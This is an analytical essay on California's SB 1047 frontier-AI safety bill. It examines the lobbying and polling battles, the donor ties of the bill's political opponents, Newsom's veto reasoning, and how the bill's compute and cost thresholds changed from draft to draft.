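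The most alarming claim in the founders' letter was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill made developers certify their safety work under penalty of perjury. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that perjury means knowingly lying, so an honest mistake about a model wouldn't count. Andreessen Horowitz was more careful on its own campaign page, where it warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the state could land a developer in jail. That was roughly true if the developer did it knowingly.

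In its reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct, but argued that executives would have to swear to guesses about how likely and how large a disaster might be. It said their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless, and that startups would struggle to pay for the legal advice. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, but it is very different from the claim that founders could go to jail for failing to predict the future.

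The Washington think tank Brookings sided with Wiener two days before the veto. According to its commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a court would have to find that a defendant knew a statement was false, and prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges. The commentary did mention a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

The jail claim can't have been a direct reason for the veto, because Wiener had removed the perjury penalty six weeks earlier. But the campaign probably weakened the bill. Opponents kept saying that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that their models were safe, although the text said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full certainty. Brookings thought this misreading had probably helped push the phrase out of the bill. Some of the campaign's influence came from false statements, but it worked more by persuading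 and frightening people than by paying them.

### The disputed poll

Shortly before the final votes in August, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) publicised a poll in which 46 per cent of likely voters opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it. It didn't publish the question at first, but Lovely obtained it for The American Prospect. The pollster, Bold Decision, had given more than 1,000 people no argument for the bill. It had told them that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay possibly tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such laws would drive companies and jobs out of California.

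CalChamber said the poll question came straight from the bill. The fines it mentioned were in the bill, but only a developer that spent more than $100 million training a model could have faced them. The question also mentioned a new state agency, which Wiener dropped from the bill three days after polling ended, so part of the question was out of date by the time CalChamber promoted the result.

The other side's polls had problems too. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found support of 59, 65 and 70 per cent in three surveys that summer. Its latest question described a law that required safety tests and held companies liable for catastrophes if they hadn't taken "appropriate precautions", which few people would oppose. The highest figure, 77 per cent, came from one question in a poll that the CAIS Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, commissioned in May. After the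 veto, the sponsors overstated this result in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) by counting "77% of California voters" among the bill's coalition.

The best guide to public opinion is the poll whose wording both sides had accepted. It found a clear majority in favour, which suggests that most Californians liked the idea of the bill, although probably not many had followed the details. Newsom therefore wasn't giving voters what they wanted when he vetoed it, so he must have had other reasons.

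### Pelosi, Lofgren and their donors

On 15 August eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter. The members complained that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios" while ignoring harms like deepfakes, as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi came out against the bill the next day, apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill.

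The opponents also cited one another. Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li and the House members among her reasons, and Lovely noticed that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter. A governor reading these statements would have overestimated how many of the opponents had reached their judgements independently.

Lovely also examined OpenSecrets campaign finance data for Lofgren and the next two signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. Among each member's 20 largest career contributors, he found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors and another $1.5 million from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The total of $4.2 million was nearly half of everything those top contributors had given. Almost $1 million of it came from Google, where Lofgren's daughter works on the legal team.

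These donation totals cover whole careers and include gifts from companies' employees. All three members represent parts of Silicon Valley, so technology workers are their constituents, and they would have donors like these whatever they thought about AI. Lovely gives no figures for the other five signatories, and he openly supported the bill. The donations make it likely that Google could get these members to hear its case, but they don't show that it determined their opinions.

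In a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risks with academics, civil society groups, industry, open-source developers and venture capital firms. They argued that the science of AI safety was too immature for such a law and that it would discourage open models. But they also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and warned that the bill might entrench the largest AI companies, a concern Google was unlikely to share. Lofgren was closer to the industry than to the bill's sponsors. Wiener said he first learned of her concerns when his staff received a letter from her.

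Pelosi may have opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to technology, although her household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia stock and options, according to her 2023 disclosure. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress, and many people expected her daughter Christine to want it too. White and Korte reported that people widely saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to undercut Wiener. Pelosi denied it and said her position had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. If the popular view was right, one of the bill's most powerful opponents was trying to keep the seat in her family, and tech money doesn't explain her opposition.

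### The supporters' own campaign

The bill's supporters campaigned in much the same way. More than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, backed it, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Jane Fonda. Their letter to Newsom, quoted by Government Technology, criticised the bill's "billionaire opponents". By then Elon Musk, also a billionaire, had supported the bill. On 26 August, a few days after talking to Dan Hendrycks, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" it. His support may not have helped with Newsom. The two had fallen out, and that summer Newsom had promised to outlaw the kind of doctored political video that Musk had shared.

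The letter from AI workers was better evidence about the bill itself. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for such companies to test their models for severe risks. The signers knew the work, and most of these companies opposed the bill. But they were a small part of the companies' staff, and the bill would have protected them if they became whistleblowers.

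Supporters also made more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September, by the sponsors' count. KQED reported that insiders on both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily that month. Opponents still outnumbered supporters by more than 3 to 1 in the Senate's tally, and they included San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, an old ally of Wiener's.

The bill passed both houses by wide margins, which is evidence against the claim that money decided its fate. Opponents could lobby six legislative committees and 120 members, and they won amendments but couldn't stop the bill. Lofgren personally urged state legislators to vote no, with little success. The money may not have had much influence, or Democrats may have felt safe voting for a popular bill because they expected Newsom to veto it. White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year, and the Legislature hadn't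 overridden a governor since 1979. If the second explanation is right, the wide margins are weaker evidence against the lobby's influence than they seem.

### CalChamber's unmet concerns

The opponents denied that they were against safety rules. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including the National Venture Capital Association, asked Newsom to veto the bill. The Chamber wrote that many of its members had supported the White House commitments and that it would back something similar in California, by executive order or by a bill the next year. It acknowledged that Wiener had removed the perjury penalty, but said the amendments had only touched "the edges of the bill".

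CalChamber listed three main problems. The first was that a developer could be liable for harm from a model somebody else had modified, which would discourage companies from releasing large open models. CalChamber compared this to blaming an engine's designer for a dangerous car. The second was that the bill required cloud companies to collect information about their customers and required a means of shutting models down. The third was that the bill's definitions were vague and badly aimed. CalChamber complained that "critical harms" could include automated phishing, that nobody could say when releasing a risky model would count as reasonable care, and that the bill measured computing power and cost instead of capability.

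Some of these criticisms were fair. Brookings agreed that a jury might find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, so the bill could have made open releases harder. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, worried about the same effect on developers who build on open models, although he told Roll Call that he wanted AI regulation. But CalChamber was still writing about "unrealistic guarantees" after the bill's standard had changed to reasonable care. A phishing campaign would have counted as a critical harm only if it caused mass casualties or did damage on the scale of $500 million.

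CalChamber's deeper objection was that the state should regulate only the uses of AI, not its development. A separate group of trade associations and think tanks made the same point in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). No amendment could have met that objection without turning SB 1047 into a different bill. The position is respectable, and the European Union's AI law partly follows it by sorting systems according to risk. But Wiener told Lofgren that several of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of that year's other AI bills, many of which regulated uses. Those companies, at least, seem to have objected to more than the regulation of development.

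### The veto message

Newsom's main objection was to regulating models by their size. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would have applied strict rules to large models doing trivial tasks and none to small models making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

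Wiener said Newsom's veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Both criticisms can be right, since a rule based on size can miss dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of big ones. Newsom's argument is weaker on the remedy. If small models were dangerous too, he could have asked the Legislature to cover them, and Wiener complained that the governor's office hadn't raised this while there was time to amend the bill. Transformer called the reasoning "nonsensical", because a broader law would have had even less chance of passing.

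The size objection closely matched CalChamber's letter of three weeks earlier, but Newsom didn't follow the industry on every point. OpenAI, CalChamber and Lofgren had all said that AI safety was a federal matter. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He also didn't mention jail, startups or open-source models, which had been the main themes of the public campaign.

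In its letter, CalChamber quoted a warning Newsom gave at a symposium in Berkeley in May, that the state could end up in a perilous position if it were to "chase a shiny object." He said this before most of the campaign against the bill had happened, so the campaign can't have given him the idea.

### Newsom's donors and friends

More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). They included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, Reed Hastings of Netflix and the investor Ron Conway. Of the donors the newspaper named, reporters have linked only Conway to the fight against SB 1047. According to Transformer, he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and seemingly threatened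 to ruin Wiener's career over the bill.

Conway is the best case for the accusation, but he had supported Wiener, the bill's author, as well as Newsom. If his backing could buy a position on AI, he should have been able to stop Wiener. It may still have mattered more to Newsom, who had more to lose. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. A politician who thinks like this can work out what donors want without a phone call or a cheque. This is the most plausible version of the charge, but also the hardest to check.

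Newsom's ties to the industry went beyond donations. Google's founders came to his wedding in 2008, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to his eldest child. At Benioff's conference in September, Newsom watched two AI leaders argue backstage about whether he should sign SB 1047. He said that with a bill like this, the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. This was a frank admission that access mattered, though both sides had access to him in that backstage argument.

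### Bought influence or shared belief

Newsom had a reason to protect AI companies whether or not they had donated to him. California relies heavily on income tax from its wealthiest residents, and its budget rises and falls with the technology industry. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto on these grounds, telling Pluribus News that Newsom saw tech as "a crown jewel of California's economy". Either this belief or a wish to repay donors would have led Newsom to veto the bill, so the veto alone doesn't show which motive he had.

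Evidence that Newsom changed his mind after hearing from a donor would help to separate donor influence from his own beliefs, but White and Korte report no such change. His earlier record suggests that he acted on his beliefs. In 2013 he published a book urging governments to adopt new technology faster, and in 2023 he vetoed a bill that would have required human drivers in heavy autonomous trucks. But he formed these views over decades among technology executives. Critics could apply James Kwak's idea of cultural capture to Wiener's evenings with AI researchers, but it fits Newsom at least as well.

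In the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom went against the industry on a bill his own politics favored. He signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for children, over the opposition of the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, whose members include some of the same companies that fought SB 1047. He also signed 17 of the many other AI bills the Legislature sent him that year, according to a lawyer quoted by Roll Call. So the industry couldn't just buy vetoes from him, although none of those bills threatened the developers of the largest models with the same kind of liability.

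A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Senator Scott Wiener's office described as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom still had the same friends and the same reasons to keep donors happy. SB 53 was milder than SB 1047, so the industry's influence may have limited what he would accept. But he was evidently willing to make AI companies keep their promises, and in the simplest version of the accusation, he had been paid to prevent that.

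## How the thresholds were set and changed, draft by draft

Sorting models by size was already federal policy when Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, though Newsom's veto message faulted the bill for it. Wiener took the threshold of 10^26 operations from an order by President Biden and kept it through every draft. He changed the conditions around it several times, usually to spare startups and people who adapt open models. The record shows fairly clearly why he made most of these changes, but seldom who asked for them.

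### Where 10^26 came from

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a level that no known model had reached. This threshold applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, and the order contains no explanation of why officials chose it.

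The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on 7 February, repeats both the order's number and its phrase. Its definition of a computing cluster also follows the order's, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second and the capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Two law firms pointed out the shared compute threshold that summer, in Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) and Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024).

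Wiener left out the order's much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. The threshold he copied mattered more in SB 1047, which attached safety duties and penalties to it, than in the order, which mostly required reports.

Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government, had helped to draft the order, including its reporting rules for the most powerful models. A RAND spokesman confirmed that its staff had taken part in the drafting. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, so money linked to effective altruism supported an institution that worked on the rule from which SB 1047 took its threshold. But Politico didn't show that RAND had proposed 10^26, or that Open Philanthropy had asked for any provision. A RAND researcher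 told colleagues that national security agencies had asked for RAND's analysis.

Compute thresholds had supporters inside the AI companies too. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that an international authority should oversee projects above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, academics and think-tank researchers, discussed using training compute to decide which models to regulate. Its lead author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded. But the idea can't be credited only to Open Philanthropy's grantees, because OpenAI, which later opposed SB 1047, had publicly proposed a version of it.

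The European Union set the threshold in its own AI law at 10^25, a tenth of Biden's figure. Ball reported that CAIS's proposal had started even lower, at 10^23.

### The first test and the twelve versions

The introduced bill also covered two other kinds of model. The first was any model that could reasonably be expected to do as well on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as one trained with 10^26 operations. The second was any model that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability. Both provisions addressed a known weakness of compute thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models every year.

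The February text referred to 10^26 operations "in 2024", which could mean that only models trained that year counted. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 2 April hearing, staff called the words a leftover from earlier drafting and wrote that Wiener had agreed to delete them. By May "in 2024" was back, this time to set a performance standard. A model now counted if it was likely to perform at least as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Because the standard was fixed while the compute needed to reach it kept falling, the bill would have covered smaller and cheaper models over time.

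BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a legislative tracking page, lists twelve versions of the bill and shows which amendments came from Wiener and which came through a committee. The table gives the threshold rules in each version.

| Version (2024) | Who amended it | Test for a newly trained model | Test for a fine-tuned model | Who could change the compute numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
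| 7 February | Introduced by Wiener | 10^26 operations "in 2024", or similar performance or general capability | None | Legislature only |
| 20 March | Wiener | 10^26, or similar performance | None | Legislature only |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 10^26, or similar performance | None | Legislature only |
| 16 and 30 April | Wiener | 10^26, or similar performance | None | Legislature only |
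| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 10^26, or performance similar to a 10^26 model of 2024 | None | Legislature only |
| 5 June | Wiener | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | More than 25 per cent of the original model's compute | Legislature only |
| 20 June | Assembly Privacy Committee | Same as 5 June | 3×10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
| 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | Same as 5 June | 3×10^25 operations | Frontier Model Division, from 2027 |
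| 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | Same as 5 June | 3×10^25 operations and a compute cost above $10 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027, with the board's approval |
| 22 August | Assembly floor | Same as 5 June | Same as 19 August | Same as 19 August |
| 3 September | Final text sent to Newsom | Same as 5 June | Same as 19 August | Same as 19 August |

Amendments don't always originate with the committee that adopts them. In August, the Appropriations Committee adopted changes that the bill's author had already negotiated.

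### The $100 million cost test

Wiener dropped the performance test on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate had passed the bill. Under the California Legislature's amended text, a model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. Salaries and data didn't count. The developer would calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the time of training, so a company with its own chips couldn't avoid the bill by claiming lower costs. The dollar threshold would rise with inflation from 2026.

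Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from the day after the bill's introduction, already described systems at the 10^26 threshold as costing more than $100 million to train. The amendment made that expected cost a legal condition.

Startups were the main reason for the change, by Wiener's account. In his 1 July letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, Wiener (2024) wrote that his wish not to sweep in startups had "already motivated several substantive amendments", and gave the $100 million requirement as an example. When the change became known, Transformer quoted him as saying, "We're not looking to cover startups." On 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) had invited developers to propose amendments. Wiener does not credit a particular company with the cost test in any of these statements,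 so the request probably came from several founders and investors.

The change didn't satisfy them. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described entrepreneurs stepping up their campaign. Later in June, opponents signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), which predicted that the new definition would cause confusion and set developers against the state regulator.

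Some of the bill's supporters were angry too. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed the changes on "industry lobbyists and hyperbolic false claims" and thought the cost test had made the compute threshold irrelevant. He argued that the old bill grew stricter as developers became more efficient, whereas the new one would grow weaker as computing became cheaper. He expected little practical harm at first, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. He also saw a political benefit, since nobody spending that much on a single model could claim to be a small developer.

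Mowshowitz had liked the February bill's design because, although it covered a wide range of models, a developer could claim an exemption for a model no more capable than others already judged safe. The Assembly Privacy Committee removed that exemption two weeks after Wiener narrowed the definition, so the June bill covered only very large models and exempted none of them.

### What 10^26 operations cost

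Whether the cost test mattered in 2024 depends on what 10^26 operations cost at the time. The best public evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta reported that training the model took about 3.8×10^25 operations and 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s.

Both inputs are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8×10^25 operations. The chip-hours imply an average of about 342 trillion operations per second per chip, or roughly 35 per cent of the H100's advertised maximum. That is normal for a very large run, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

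Scaled up from these figures, a run of 10^26 operations, 2.63 times the size of Meta's, would take about 81 million chip-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour. That is well above $100 million, so the compute threshold determines whether the bill applies. If the price were below about $1.23 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and the cost threshold would determine it instead.

| Price per H100 hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Deciding test | Smallest covered model |
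|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $325 million | Compute | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $162 million | Compute | 10^26 |
| $1.23 | $100 million | Both | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $81 million | Cost | 1.23×10^26 |
| $0.80 | $65 million | Cost | 1.54×10^26 |

In mid-2024 the large cloud companies charged well over $2 an hour, and smaller providers offered prices close to $2. The cost test would therefore have excluded few if any models that year. Mowshowitz thought it might start excluding models within months, based on a rough estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost $70 million on the newest chips, or $110 million on older ones. Clark's lower figure fits a price of about $2.50 an hour if the chips run at their full advertised speed. Meta's chips ran far below that speed, so the figure was probably too low by half or more.

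Mowshowitz was still right about the direction. If computing became 25 per cent cheaper each year, the $162 million would fall to $100 million in a little over a year and a half, in early 2026, about when the bill's annual audits were due to begin. The cost test might have had no effect while legislators were debating it, then determined which models the bill covered for most of the time it would have been in force.

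Coverage could also depend on the "average market prices" used in the calculation, which the developer was the first to assess. A developer just above 10^26 operations could be covered by the bill at $1.25 an hour but not at $1.20. Few companies would have built a model so close to the threshold, though, and the developer's assessment had to be reasonable even if it was wrong.

### Fine-tuning and the power to revise the numbers

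The early drafts set no point at which responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed from the company that released the original to whoever trained it further. A modified copy of a covered model remained a derivative however much work went into it, which worried companies that released open models.

On 5 June Wiener set the limit at 25 per cent of the compute used for the original. Mowshowitz, a prominent defender of the bill, called this "The Big Fix" and said it was essentially his own suggestion, though he offers no evidence that Wiener got it from him. Open-source developers also supported the rule. Using a percentage had a practical drawback because the original developer had to give others enough information to work out whether they had passed the limit.

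On 20 June, the Assembly Privacy Committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed limit of 3×10^25 operations. The two rules set the same limit for an original model of 1.2×10^26 operations. For anything larger, the fixed limit makes the fine-tuner responsible after less further training. With an original of 4×10^26, for example, the old rule would have required 10^26 operations of further training, and the new one required 3×10^25. The committee's documents don't name anyone who asked for the fixed number.

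In their June analysis, staff of the California Legislature's privacy committee compared leaked figures for GPT-4 with OpenAI's advice on fine-tuning. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, but a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000, some 65 million times fewer. The original developer would remain responsible for its model's safety through an enormous amount of tampering, and the staff wrote that it wasn't clear this was possible.

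Their solution was to let a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, revise the compute numbers from 2027. It could raise the main threshold if 10^26 models turned out to be harmless, or lower it if better training methods made smaller ones dangerous. It would have to follow the scientific literature and accepted national and international standards. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million figure.

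That last restriction, which left the cost test to legislators, limited the regulator more than it appears to. If the regulator had lowered the compute threshold to the European figure of 10^25 operations, Llama 3.1 405B would still have been exempt. It used nearly four times that much compute, but at $2 per GPU-hour it would have cost about $62 million to train, too little to meet the cost test. At that price, the smallest covered model would have used about 6.2×10^25 operations. The staff noted that legislators might have to lower the cost test themselves if dangerous models became cheap.

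### The Andreessen Horowitz letter

On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener's July letter with its own. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, sent the reply, according to Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024). The firm's first detailed complaint was that SB 1047 would burden startups through "arbitrary and shifting thresholds". It made several arguments for this, which vary a lot in quality.

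The firm argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even young AI companies routinely spent more on training. It noted that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. But the bill counted only the cost of compute for a single model, and that model also had to exceed 10^26 operations. At Meta's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, one training run of that size would have cost a startup $162 million, not including salaries. Few startups had that much money, and those that did were not really small.

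The firm also wrote that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4 already exceeded the fine-tuning limit of 3×10^25. It misread the limit, which applied to further training of a model that the bill already covered. These three were new models, which had to pass 10^26 to be covered. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from a group that favours AI regulation, stated that no available model reached the bill's threshold. Since there was no covered model to fine-tune, the bill covered no fine-tuned models either.

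Its next claim, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, conflicts with the definition of a developer in the June amendments. Only a person who trained or fine-tuned a model with enough compute had a developer's duties. Someone who made a small change produced a "covered model derivative", and the duties stayed with the original developer.

The firm had a better argument, which was that a compute threshold would soon be out of date. It cited an estimate that the compute behind leading models was growing 4.1 times a year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 405B would pass 10^26 in about eight months. It also compared the bill with American export controls from the 1990s on "supercomputers", whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed. This is a good objection to a threshold based only on compute, but Wiener had already answered it in June with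 the $100 million cost test, which would keep the bill from reaching cheap computing however fast it became.

Andreessen Horowitz's letter made its strongest argument about fine-tuning. The firm wrote that the July text covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and the Frontier Model Division could change the thresholds after 2026. The firm exaggerated when it said there were no guardrails on that power, but the $100 million floor protected only newly trained models. Because fine-tuning had no dollar minimum, the regulator could in principle have cut its threshold to a level that a startup could reach.

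Wiener had already written, in the July letter that the firm was answering, that developers would have no duties unless they spent at least $100 million on a model or used "massive amounts of compute" to fine-tune one. That was accurate for the bill as it stood, but it didn't address what a regulator might do later. He addressed that in the amendments of 15 August, thirteen days after the firm's letter.

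### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Journalists mostly credited Anthropic for those amendments. On 23 July the company had written to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the Legislature changed it. Its main demand was that the state focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe rather than policing their safety practices beforehand. It wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. It also asked the Legislature to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule on uniform pricing, narrow the whistleblower section and remove the duty on cloud companies to check their customers.

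Anthropic got much of what it had asked for. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of the CAIS Action Fund, lists the changes. The amendments limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat, removed the Frontier Model Division and the pricing rule, made the quality of the safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care, and lightened contractors' whistleblower duties. The final bill kept the cloud companies' customer checks. Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry".

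The thresholds weren't among Anthropic's main requests. Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, reported that the company objected to complex legal obligations and to negligence lawsuits where no disaster had occurred. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* connected Anthropic with the limits on the attorney general's power to sue, and listed the new fine-tuning rule separately, among the other changes.

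That new rule was a permanent floor of $10 million. A person who spent less than that on compute to fine-tune a covered model would not have a developer's duties. Calvin wrote that the aim was to protect the open-source ecosystem and that no government agency could change the figure. He also described a clarification that each person would count only their own compute, because people often build on open models that others have already fine-tuned by an unknown amount.

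The floor closed the gap that Andreessen Horowitz had described, but that doesn't prove the firm's letter led to the change. Calvin credited talks with industry, academic and open-source groups. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), Wiener also attributed several changes to concerns about open-source systems, without naming a source. Critics of the bill had been raising such concerns for months. The letter is the clearest written statement of the gap before the amendment.

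The $10 million floor would have had almost no immediate effect. At Meta's rate, 3×10^25 operations take about 24 million chip-hours, or $49 million at $2 an hour. The price would have had to fall to about 41 cents an hour for anyone to reach the compute limit for less than $10 million. The floor would have mattered only as a limit on the regulator after 2026, when the Government Operations Agency would have taken over the power to revise the compute numbers. If the agency had made no rules, the old numbers would have stayed in force.

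The people who thought Wiener had given away too much in August did not complain about the thresholds. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), who run the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, accused the technology lobby of turning "a watchdog into a lapdog". They cited the loss of the state agency and the attorney general's weaker powers. The cost test, which did more to limit the bill's future reach, had been in the text since June.

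The August drafting also left what looks like a mistake. The California Legislature's final text defines a derivative to include a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a copy that somebody fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor, on that ground, a derivative. The committee's staff had worried about such cheap tampering in June. The drafters probably repeated the cost condition from the definition of a covered model without noticing that it had the opposite effect here. The original developer would still have had to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, so a court could have reduced the damage. If applied literally, the error would have helped companies that release open models, but nobody appears to have asked for it.

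## Whose interests the thresholds served

Startups gained the most from the 2024 changes to SB 1047's thresholds, probably because Wiener needed to win over legislators and the governor. Safety donors probably preferred the February draft to the final one. The largest AI companies gained the least, since the thresholds put the bill's duties almost entirely on them.

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a shift away from the public interest that the beneficiaries intended and plausibly caused. For a threshold, the public interest is to cover models that could cause a catastrophe and leave the others alone. The table compares the bill with the thresholds each group would probably have chosen for itself, rather than with the February text, because the sponsors had helped with that text and any early influence would already be in it.

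| Interest | Thresholds it would favour | What the bill did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety donors | A low compute figure, and tests that tighten as models improve | Kept 10^26; Wiener dropped the tightening test in June |
| Largest AI companies, to hold back rivals | A line low enough to catch smaller developers | Set a line that no existing model had reached |
| Largest AI companies, to avoid duties | No size test, or rules on uses only | Used a size test that singled them out |
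| Startups and their investors | A high dollar floor that no regulator could lower | Added a $100 million floor in June and a $10 million one for fine-tuning in August |
| Wiener, to win votes | A number with official backing, and cheap concessions to popular opponents | Copied the federal number, then made concessions to startups and open-source developers |

### Safety donors

The donors published no preferred threshold, so the best guide to their preferences is what the groups they funded asked for. CAIS had proposed a threshold of 10^23. A donor who feared only the most powerful models might still have been content with 10^26.

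Compute thresholds suited AI governance researchers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI that appeared while the bill was before the Assembly, calls them the most popular way to decide which models such rules should cover. But governments had adopted them too. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes SB 1047 as having nearly joined Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act in using them. EU negotiators had agreed on 10^25 two months before Wiener introduced his bill, but he used the looser federal figure.

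The February draft's performance test is better evidence of the donors' influence, because Biden's order had nothing like it. The test would have grown stricter as training became more efficient, which is what somebody worried about catastrophe would want. But it also fits the public interest, because a model that performs as well as a 10^26 model is presumably about as dangerous. And Wiener dropped the test in June 2024, in a year when the Action Fund took in about five times as much money as in 2023. The case against the donors on the thresholds fails Carpenter and Moss's test, because the policy moved away from what the donors probably wanted.

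### The largest AI companies

SB 1047's thresholds exempted the incumbents' smaller rivals, so they don't fit the usual charge that incumbents welcome rules those rivals can't afford. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill throughout the summer, which makes it unlikely that they meant to capture it. Anthropic negotiated over the bill, but its main demands concerned enforcement, not thresholds.

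OpenAI and Google might still have gained some advantage over Meta, which releases open models. The fine-tuning limit would have left the original developer responsible for a model even after others had modified it considerably, a risk that companies with closed models barely face. But OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, so any such advantage would have been a side effect.

A better argument is that compliance costs could deter new companies from crossing the threshold, even though small firms were exempt. All of SB 1047's duties applied as soon as a company crossed it. If, for illustration, the safety protocol, testing records and annual audit cost $5 million, they would add 5 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5 per cent to that of a $1 billion one. Penalties rose with the cost of compute, so they didn't put smaller developers at the same disadvantage, but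 most of the paperwork would have cost a newcomer about as much as it would have cost Google. A newcomer might also have worried more than Google about lawsuits, since Google could pay damages that would bankrupt a startup.

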